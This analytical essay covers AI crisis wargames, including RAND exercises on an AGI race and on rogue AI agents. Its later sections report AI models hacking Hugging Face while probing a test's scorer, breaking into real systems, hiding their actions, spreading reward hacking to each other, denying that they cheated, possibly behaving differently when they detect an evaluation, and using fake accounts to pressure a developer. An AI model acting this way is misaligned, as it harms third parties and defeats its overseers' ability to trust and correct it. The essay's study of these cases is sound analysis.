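In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published a laboratory experiment that compared three ways for a group to make a strategic decision. In dialectical inquiry, half the group proposes a plan and the other half answers with a plan built on opposing assumptions. In devil's advocacy, the other half criticises the plan without offering an alternative. In consensus, members talk until they agree.

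Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, two kinds of structured conflict, both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Of the two, dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

A group might do well only because it had one very good member. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) therefore compared groups with their members. Groups that used structured conflict produced significantly better assumptions than their average member had, while consensus groups did not. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes a comparison of the same three methods in a business game with business students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry led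 to the best long-term planning, and this time its participants were also the most satisfied, so the conflict need not be unpleasant.

These experiments are more relevant to an analyst than the research on debriefs because two of them measured the quality of assumptions directly. But they differ from an AI crisis, for which judges have no past cases to check an assumption against. The results are therefore a good reason to build opposition into an exercise, but a weaker reason to expect the resulting assumptions to be true.

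### Coding the arguments

The organisers will collect too many arguments to remember, so an analyst divides the notes or transcripts into exchanges and writes rules for labelling them. Each exchange runs from when someone raises a question until the group moves on. The five kinds of dispute described earlier would make a reasonable first set of labels, with narrower ones for topics such as controllability. Two people should then apply the rules separately, because one person's labels may reflect little more than how that person reads the exchanges.

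Suppose that two coders read 100 exchanges and decide whether each is about the controllability of AI:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But they would sometimes have agreed by luck. Each coder says "yes" 40% of the time, so if they were labelling at random at those rates, both would say "yes" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of cases and both would say "no" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

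κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A widely used scale by Landis and Koch labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though they admitted that their dividing lines were arbitrary. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 exchanges. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.42 to 0.75, and even that is probably too narrow because exchanges from the same run are not independent.

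A kappa of 0.58 is high enough to support the claim that controllability came up often. Both coders found it in 30 exchanges and at least one found it in 50, so it is fair to say it came up in somewhere between a third and a half of exchanges. This kappa is too low to support a claim that officials raised it in 42% of their exchanges and engineers in 38%, because the coders disagree by more than those four percentage points. A single exchange that only one coder labelled "yes" is also too uncertain to base an argument on.

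Raw agreement can be very misleading when a topic is rare. If two coders both said "yes" to 2 exchanges and "no" to 88, and disagreed on the other 10, with each saying "yes" to five, they would agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be only about 0.23. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli checked their coding with raw agreement alone. One of them coded every article, both coded a subset, and they agreed on more than 90% of that subset. That may be adequate for plain facts, such as whether a study used video, but it would be weak evidence that coders can reliably judge what a minister's remark took for granted.

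The 20 exchanges the coders disagreed on are worth reading closely. A player might have said, "By the time the company picks up the phone, it'll be too late." One coder takes this as a claim about how fast the agent spreads, and the other takes it as a complaint about the company. The coders could decide that an exchange counts as about controllability only if somebody mentions what the AI can do, then try the new rule on exchanges that neither has seen. If they recoded the same 100, any improvement in agreement would mostly reflect their memory of discussing them.

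### Checking the assumption with the players

Even perfect agreement between two readers would show only that they read the notes in the same way. To get from the label "controllability" to an assumption, the analyst still has to write down the statement the players disagree about and check that this disagreement explains their advice.

For the argument about the server, the proposed sentence was "The agent can move to another machine without human help." If the players filled in cards, the analyst can look for the sentence there. If the interior minister put the chance of this at 70% and the agency head put it at 20%, the sentence could explain why they gave different advice. If both wrote 50%, it can't, and the analyst should look at how much each of them feared an accident or a fuel shortage.

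As a last check, the analyst sends the sentence to both players. The interior minister may reply that she had no strong view about whether the agent could move, but wanted the trains stopped because nobody would know if it did. That is a belief about detection, so testing whether AI agents can copy themselves would not change her mind. She would want to know how quickly the government could find a second server.

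## Do players believe what they are told about AI capabilities, and does being first matter?

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which players hear two claims about AGI before anything has broken or anyone is in danger. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the US government for direct support.

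The players argued about whether the claims about AI capabilities were true, what was holding AI companies back, and what the United States would lose if China achieved those capabilities first. Their answers matched the policies they wanted. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who stressed safety would give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China that serves both countries' long-term security.

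Predd and colleagues mostly describe players' beliefs as producing their advice, but the advice players already favour could also shape what they believe. A player who arrives wanting to outcompete China has a motive to find the Chinese programme credible and the safety risks remote. "Stressing" safety could reflect either a belief or a value, and only the belief would respond to new evidence about AI.

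### Claims that nobody at the table could check

The intelligence report could be right that the party had made its decision even if the party was wrong that 12 months would be enough. The budget was at least imaginable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2023 projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment. But the agencies couldn't learn from the party's minutes whether that much money could buy AGI in a year, because that is a question about AI.

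The American company wanted help, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. But a company that really had built AGI might also ask for help, for instance to protect the system from theft. If the company would have asked either way, its request is not evidence for or against the claim. Players needed someone to examine the system, and Girven lists credible technical verification among the common themes of the six runs.

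There has now been a real attempt at this, although it examined a different sort of claim. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit evaluator, got unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

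A government might insist on seeing everything, but that would help less than the players may have hoped. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to put it together. An inspector with full access could probably expose a bluff, but would find it harder to decide whether a truly impressive system counts as AGI.

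### What counts as AGI?

Recommendations in Two Moonshots depended on how much time players thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. The choice of definition can therefore settle much of the argument before players discuss what to recommend.

Abraham and colleagues define AGI in two ways in the same report. In their introduction, it is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. For their analysis, it is a technology that breaks sharply with existing AI and brings materially different benefits. A system could easily meet the first definition but not the second. If models improve a little every month, one will eventually pass any fixed threshold, but little may change when it does.

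Two players could both believe the company and still disagree about whether there was an emergency. One may accept only that a program can do most office work, while the other also concludes that the world has suddenly changed. A facilitator who asked only whether they believed the company would record that they agreed.

Recent figures also show that agents' measured success depends heavily on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A company could honestly announce that it had passed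 a threshold for one kind of work while remaining far short on another.

Writing the threshold down in advance helps, but less than one might expect. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

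The requirement about causes is especially open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so something else can evidently double a company's pace.

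Officials may be able to avoid some of this by not waiting for agreement on what counts as AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants at a January meeting that included two members of Congress discussed which warning signs might mark a transition to more general and autonomous systems. A government can watch for an AI that runs a research project on its own, without first deciding whether to call it AGI.

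### How much time is there?

Players who expected AGI to bring a lasting first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Those procedures exist partly to catch mistakes, so it matters a great deal whether the urgency is justified.

Since the six runs, evidence about the pace of progress has improved. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

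After that change, a player would find it harder to defend the assumption that nothing important could happen within 12 months. But "seven times as fast" describes loss at one company. It doesn't mean that AI in general is becoming more capable seven times as fast, or that a seven-year forecast should shrink to one year.

Loss can stay the same while models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

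The cause of the change is also uncertain. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got two years' worth of ordinary improvements at once. If so, the steep part of the line shows a company catching up, and the line should flatten. If AI agents are doing more and more of the research, the line could instead get steeper. An official deciding whether to bypass normal procedures would want to know which to expect, but she can't tell from the few models released since February.

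Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one possible explanation, a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use additional output. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact but does not rule it out.

### What holds the companies back?

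Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Each proposal assumes a different bottleneck. Cheap electricity, for example, is of little use to a company that has run out of good training data.

There is some evidence that data is important. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training about 12 times more compute-efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient.

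This partly supports the players who asked about data, but the experiments were small, with at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations each, and the gains came from collecting and filtering public text. No one knows whether decades of diplomatic cables or satellite images would help in the same way. If gw is right, OpenAI's recent bottleneck was its own difficulty in scaling up pretraining, which neither a power station nor an archive would have fixed.

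### Would a lead last?

Players debated how a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage would last. Players who believed more strongly in a lasting advantage more seriously considered options that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China in a crisis.

Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). Such a weapon would justify a race only if the leader could build and use it before the other side copied it or found a defence.

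Faster progress changes the size of a lead but does not determine how long it lasts, so it does not settle whether being first matters. Suppose two countries each gain 10 points a year on an invented capability scale, and one is six months ahead, which gives it a 5-point lead. If both speed up sevenfold, the same six months is worth 35 points, but the follower still reaches any given level six months later. A player who thinks six months is enough to do something irreversible should now be more worried, but one who thinks governments and armies take years to adopt anything need not be.

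If the leader speeds up and the follower does not, the gap grows in both points and time. This is the best argument for a lasting advantage, and it makes the evidence about AI agents doing research relevant, because a lead that speeds up the leader's own research could keep widening. The lead would shrink if the follower could steal the model, buy access to the same research agents, or learn from published work which approaches were worth trying.

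Competition between AI companies so far suggests that being first may not give a permanent lead. By nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI sped up in 2024, overtook the others and dominated for a while, until Anthropic also sped up, caught up and moved ahead. OpenAI's lead didn't last even though it came from a real change in its rate of progress. But these are two American companies that can hire each other's staff, and neither was trying to disable the other, as a country with a decisive weapon might.

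### The race as a game

Abraham and colleagues assume a value for the first-mover advantage and work out what follows, without trying to find out whether the advantage exists. In their simplest model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive *A*, and the other will receive *B*.

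If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, because a disaster would harm both countries. A country facing a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) by accelerating, and loses *c*.

With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. One country's expected payoffs are then:

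| Shared cost of acceleration | Neither accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| *c* = 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50, when they could have had 60 if both had been cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the cost is 30, the countries are in what economists call a coordination game. Each does best by being cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious, and by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate.

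The players' other disputes fit into the same formula. If a crash programme can't fix the real bottleneck, accelerating hardly improves a country's chances. With *x* = 0.45, the gain falls to 4. If the follower would catch up quickly, *B* might be 80 instead of 20, and the gain falls to 5. In either case, a cost of 10 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, even for a player who thinks AGI will be enormously valuable.

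Disagreement about timing matters in a version with many rounds, where AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p* and countries earn smaller returns while they wait. In the case with a cost of 10, accelerating brings a net gain of 10. If a country earns 2 more per round when both stay cautious than when it races alone, and each must pick a pace and stick to it, mutual caution is stable when 10 × (1 − *p*)/*p* is less than 2. The left side is 10 at *p* = 0.5, which makes mutual caution unstable, and about 1.1 at *p* = 0.9, which makes it stable. Two players who agree about the prize and the danger could therefore give opposite advice because one expects AGI sooner.

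The model weakens the case for the entente that some players wanted. In the first turn of Two Moonshots, China has apparently already decided to race, and the table shows that, at either cost, a country facing a racing rival does better by racing too. The disaster risk is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so holding back while the rival races does not reduce it.

Those players may have been reasoning clearly, but they must have rejected some part of this argument. They may have thought that China could still change its mind, since it had only decided to start a programme and had not finished one. Or they may have thought that two reckless programmes are more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues mention as an extension. With the numbers above, a country should hold back if joining the race would add more than 20 to the cost.

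An entente also requires each side to know that the other is keeping to it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries with good reasons to cooperate will need ways to share information and verify commitments. The players had trouble checking a company's claim, and checking a foreign government's would be harder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. This exchange between competitors is promising, but Mowshowitz notes that differences in data and in how models divide up text make scores hard to compare across companies, so a treaty couldn't simply set one number for everybody.

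Abraham and colleagues call their model mathematically neutral, and its algebra is, but the assumption that AGI arrives as a single event in one country fits the views of players who believe in a finish line much better than the views of those who don't. The model also assumes that both countries see the benefits and risks in the same way, although even players on the American side disagreed about them. The report lists differing perceptions among its limitations, as well as the possibility that the follower does better than the leader.

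Another RAND proposal is meant to make less depend on the answer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whichever course the race takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. Much of this looks like a no-regret action, a step worth taking whichever side of a dispute is right. A player who thinks a few months' lead will decide everything might still object to spending money on resilience instead of speed.

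### Cyber Surprise

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, which RAND reported in March 2026 after six runs, disagreed about whether to disclose a rival's capability, acquire it or disrupt it. Each option makes sense only under particular beliefs about how long the rival's advantage would last and what would end it.

A player who thinks defenders can use a warning faster than other attackers can would favour disclosure, while one who expects the opposite would keep quiet. Acquiring the capability makes sense if the United States can reproduce it in time and if having it would deter the rival or help build a defence, but the fact that the rival has it doesn't establish either condition.

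Disruption requires the most confidence. Its supporters have to believe that the intelligence is accurate, that an attack would reach every important copy, and that rebuilding would take the rival long enough to justify risking retaliation. Someone who thinks the rival could restore the system from a backup within a week has little reason to take that risk, however dangerous the capability is. Tests of AI systems can help assess some of this, such as how quickly a model finds and repairs software weaknesses, but not how many copies a foreign government keeps or what it would do if it lost one.

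## Who or what is acting, and does it mean to?

The players in Cyber Surprise knew which country they were dealing with, but those in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise first had to decide who was attacking. Their answer determined what they wanted to do about China. Smith and colleagues reported on four runs in October 2025.

### A cyberattack with no known culprit

The first turn opens with a cyberattack on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines controlled by software. The attackers have hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. The attack has killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and the briefing does not identify who is responsible.

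The second turn takes place a week later. Players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive, and they do not communicate.

Seven of the 50 players were current or former principals (the most senior officials), and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The mix varied a lot between runs. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts. RAND invited officials from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and looked for outside analysts in universities and think tanks. Smith and colleagues do not list anyone from an AI company, although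 many players thought the government would have to borrow expertise from one.

The players' recommendations depended on seven key issues:

- who carried out the attack, and whether China was involved
- what similar attacks might follow in the next few days
- whether the government could shut down particular cyber-physical systems without shutting down all of them
- which vulnerable infrastructure to unplug
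- which emergency social and economic measures would reduce the threat, and what side effects they would have
- how the public would react, which came up in two runs
- what a rogue AI agent intended, and how to communicate with it

### How the culprit determined the policy

| Assumed culprit | Recommended response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
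| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

Players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. Trying one response and then the other would not help much either, because a rogue agent could spread far during a week of mobilisation.

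The choice between deterring a rival and cooperating with it may be a little less stark than it seems. Players in all four runs thought it would help to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis, and they also wanted ways to deter other countries from exploiting the chaos. A government can deter a rival and keep a direct line open to it, as Washington and Moscow did for much of the Cold War. But it can't easily share details of its weakest networks with a country it may be about to fight.

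Since so much depended on the culprit, players wanted the government to get better at attribution, working out who or what caused an incident. They could still differ on how long to wait for an answer. In the earlier invented example, wrongly cooperating with the rival meant a loss of 10, and wrongly mobilising against it meant a loss of 6. A player who thinks the rival and the AI are equally likely culprits would mobilise, with an expected loss of 3. If investigators could name the culprit for certain, her expected loss would fall to zero, so she should wait for them as long as the loss from the delay is less than 3. A colleague who is 95% sure that the AI is to blame would cooperate, with an expected loss of only 0.5, so if the delay meant a loss of 1, he should act immediately even though she should wait.

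Players who fear the same mistakes equally can still disagree about whether to wait, because some are surer than others. The threat of further attacks makes delay riskier for both sides. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards prevention, even if the preventive steps were disruptive.

They also looked for no-regret actions to take before anyone identified the culprit. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

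The plans are the safest of these, since little is lost if nobody needs them. Isolating a data centre is harder to call no-regret because hospitals and banks may depend on it. In every run, some players also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI, which needs data centres too. Someone who believed the attack was a single act by terrorists who had no means of repeating it could reasonably regret the disruption. Most of the measures on the list would be more worthwhile before a crisis than during one.

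### Shutting down the machines

In every run, players wanted to shut down infected systems and doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and they would need help from the companies that built and operated them, including some companies abroad. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors to decide what infrastructure to protect, but the list was not detailed enough for them to work out what to unplug.

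Shutdown switches were one possible remedy. Some players thought these would have to be physical parts of the machines, presumably because an agent that controls a robot's software could disable a software switch. In two runs, players who went back to consider what the government could have done earlier also raised concerns about security and civil rights. Attackers could target a switch that stops every delivery robot in a city, and a government might be tempted to misuse it.

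The clearest unresolved disagreement was about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some players thought the threat might justify this as a kind of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could worsen the damage and destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither of the two groups that discussed this reached a consensus.

Players who disagree about sending civilians to smash robots could still believe the same things about the agents' motives. The plan makes sense if the authorities can't stop the robots remotely and ordinary people can recognise a dangerous one. An opponent might doubt either point, or might accept both and still think the country needs its robots. An organiser could learn which by asking whether a reliable list of infected machines would change the player's mind.

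### Direction, accident and goals

The question "China, terrorists or a rogue AI?" combines three questions: whether a person or state directed the AI, whether the harm was deliberate or accidental, and whether an AI can have goals of its own. Smith and colleagues list separate requests from players for a way to trace an agent's origin or owner, a way to tell an accident from an attack, and an analysis of a rogue agent's psychology. But the players treated the three questions as one when they chose policies.

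In these invented versions of the Los Angeles attack, the answers come apart:

| What happened | Did a person direct the attack? | Did that person intend the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese general orders it | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals use an agent to extort money from a power company, and traffic signals fail | Yes | No |
| An agent escapes from a test at a Chinese laboratory | No | Nobody directed it |
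| An agent escapes from a test at an American company | No | Nobody directed it |

Knowing where an agent came from is not enough to choose a policy. If the agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, a player who blames China and a player who blames a rogue AI are both partly right. Tracing the agent to the laboratory would support the first player, who might then mobilise against the country whose engineers know most about how to stop the agent.

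Something similar to the American version, but without the deaths, happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a security breach. A few days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). OpenAI had been evaluating two models, one of them unreleased. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). The agents seem to have mainly been trying to learn how an automated program scored their test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

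An official who asked whether this was an accident or an attack would need to say whose intentions she meant. OpenAI did not intend the breach. The agents worked towards it too persistently for it to have been an accident, but nothing in METR's account of their motive suggests that they were trying to hurt Hugging Face. Finding this out took three investigators six days at OpenAI's offices, with access and help from the company that a foreign laboratory might not give. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack.

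Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. If a person broke into a real system believing it was a simulation, most people would call the break-in deliberate and the harm accidental.

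In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed more than the configuration mistake. It cited a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A player would have trouble choosing a single cause. Better security would have prevented the break-ins, but a model that stopped when it had reason to doubt that the systems were simulated might have prevented them too.

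Anthropic also had trouble finding out what its own models had done. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A government investigating agents on rented or stolen computers might have no transcripts to search.

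### Can an AI system have intent?

The players wanted to understand a rogue agent's motivations and psychology so that they could communicate with it. Some also wanted rules of engagement for such a system, which was a new kind of threat to the United States. In making these requests, the players assumed that there was a psychology to analyse, and perhaps only one. But the second turn describes many agents, which could have different instructions and goals, so a message that satisfied one might mean nothing to another.

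The best reason to describe an AI system as having goals is that doing so can help people predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance". Someone playing against a chess computer can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, officials could describe AI systems as having intentions without first deciding whether they are conscious.

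Prediction matters most in situations that nobody can safely test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith asks how developers could shape an advanced AI's motivations well enough to prevent it from going rogue even when it had a real chance of succeeding. Developers can't safely test this by giving a system that chance. Its good behavior in harmless situations is reassuring only if the cause of that behavior will also be at work in dangerous ones, and "motivation" is a convenient name for that cause.

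Technical researchers already use the vocabulary of intent. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent "knowingly" exceeded its scope, and for deception, which is the steps it took to hide what it was doing. Twenty-five cases involve both. Concealment is awkward to explain without some idea of a goal, because a program that merely malfunctions has no reason to hide it.

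There is also evidence that models sometimes break rules they have recognised. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took prohibited actions in security tests after raising concerns about them, so ignorance of the rules can't explain its behaviour.

The case against starts from how easily the behaviour changes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate was 94% when that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An analyst who judged one agent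 honest after studying it alone would have predicted the group's behaviour very badly.

This weakens the idea of a fixed character more than the idea of a goal. When people copy their colleagues' cheating, we still think they have intentions. Some of the change also lasted. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of anyone else's work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

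A more practical objection is that talk of intent can mislead people about what to do next. When an opponent wants something, officials can threaten, bargain or offer a way out. These tactics would have been little use against agents that were trying to work out a test's scoring program, whereas ending the test might have removed the reason for the attack. Talk of intent can also draw attention away from the company that gave the agents their task and failed to contain them.

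A modest definition of a goal would preserve most of the benefit. Under this definition, an agent has a goal if it keeps pursuing the same result when someone blocks its usual route. The railway's timetabling agent qualifies if it was the one that rented a server after engineers withdrew its password, and "refused" would then be a fair description of its behaviour. That still wouldn't show that the agent wanted to endanger the city, since it might only have been trying to keep freight on time.

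### When nobody reveals the culprit

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, the briefing confirms that AI agents are responsible. This let players move on to the problem RAND most wanted them to consider, but it means the runs can't show how long officials would keep doubting that a rogue AI was responsible. A player who had spent the first turn blaming China had to accept the new facts or stop playing along. In a real crisis, the confirmation would come from an intelligence agency or an AI company, and officials could doubt that source's competence or motives. Anyone who thinks AI only acts on human orders could also reply that investigators haven't yet found the person who gave them.

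The first turn is not a good measure of disbelief either, because people who have accepted an invitation to an exercise about AGI have an obvious reason to suspect an AI. Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. That would help to show how useful such a capability is, but it would leave even less room for doubt.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a more ambiguous scenario in Washington on 8 April 2025. Its account, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), describes uncertain intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. The picture then became more confusing, with signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. Some players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others foreign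 actors, including China.

This is closer to what officials would probably face. Because someone plays China, the American side also can't assume how Beijing would respond to a request for help. Like RAND's players, the teams struggled with how to verify intelligence, how to contain the threat and what response would be proportionate. But the Institute for Security and Technology lists these themes without reporting who took which position, so readers can't trace them to assumptions about AI.

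It does quote one participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. RAND's players also noticed that there was no plan, but they wanted the government to write a detailed one. The two views are compatible if the plan covers steps that are useful against many culprits, such as isolating infected machines, but not if officials expect to use it to work out whom to blame.

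An organiser could combine the two designs by running an ambiguous scenario several times and having players write down, after each new piece of evidence, how likely they think each culprit is. The players whose estimates barely change would be the most interesting to question in the debrief.

### Evidence for a diagnosis

Someone trying to diagnose an agent's intent could start with how models of its kind usually behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, includes the average rate at which agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In results published by early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

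Gray Swan classifies this test under loss of control. As the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) suggests, the reasoning is that a model willing to cheat when little is at stake may behave worse when more is. That is plausible. Even the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, is not negligible, since it would mean 8,000 cases of cheating in every million runs if everyday work resembled the tests.

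But the rate measures behaviour, and different motives could produce the same behaviour. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The result would be the same whether the agent had overlooked the other team or had noticed and not cared. A high rate also doesn't rule out a human attacker. Investigators who traced the Los Angeles attack to a model that cheats more than half the time might suspect that it had acted alone, but a state planning an attack might choose such a model because it breaks rules so readily.

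Asking the agent is not a reliable alternative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on security tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and had not prompted any model to cheat. The players in Robot Insurgency hoped that understanding an agent's psychology would help them communicate with it, but even if it did, they would still need a way to check what the agent told them.

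Experts with access to detailed records can also disagree about why a model behaved as it did. In nine of 43 runs of a security test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had detected that they were being evaluated.

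The disagreement matters well beyond that test. If training improved the models, a low cheating rate is some evidence of how they will behave in a crisis, but it could be badly misleading if they behave well because they recognise a test.

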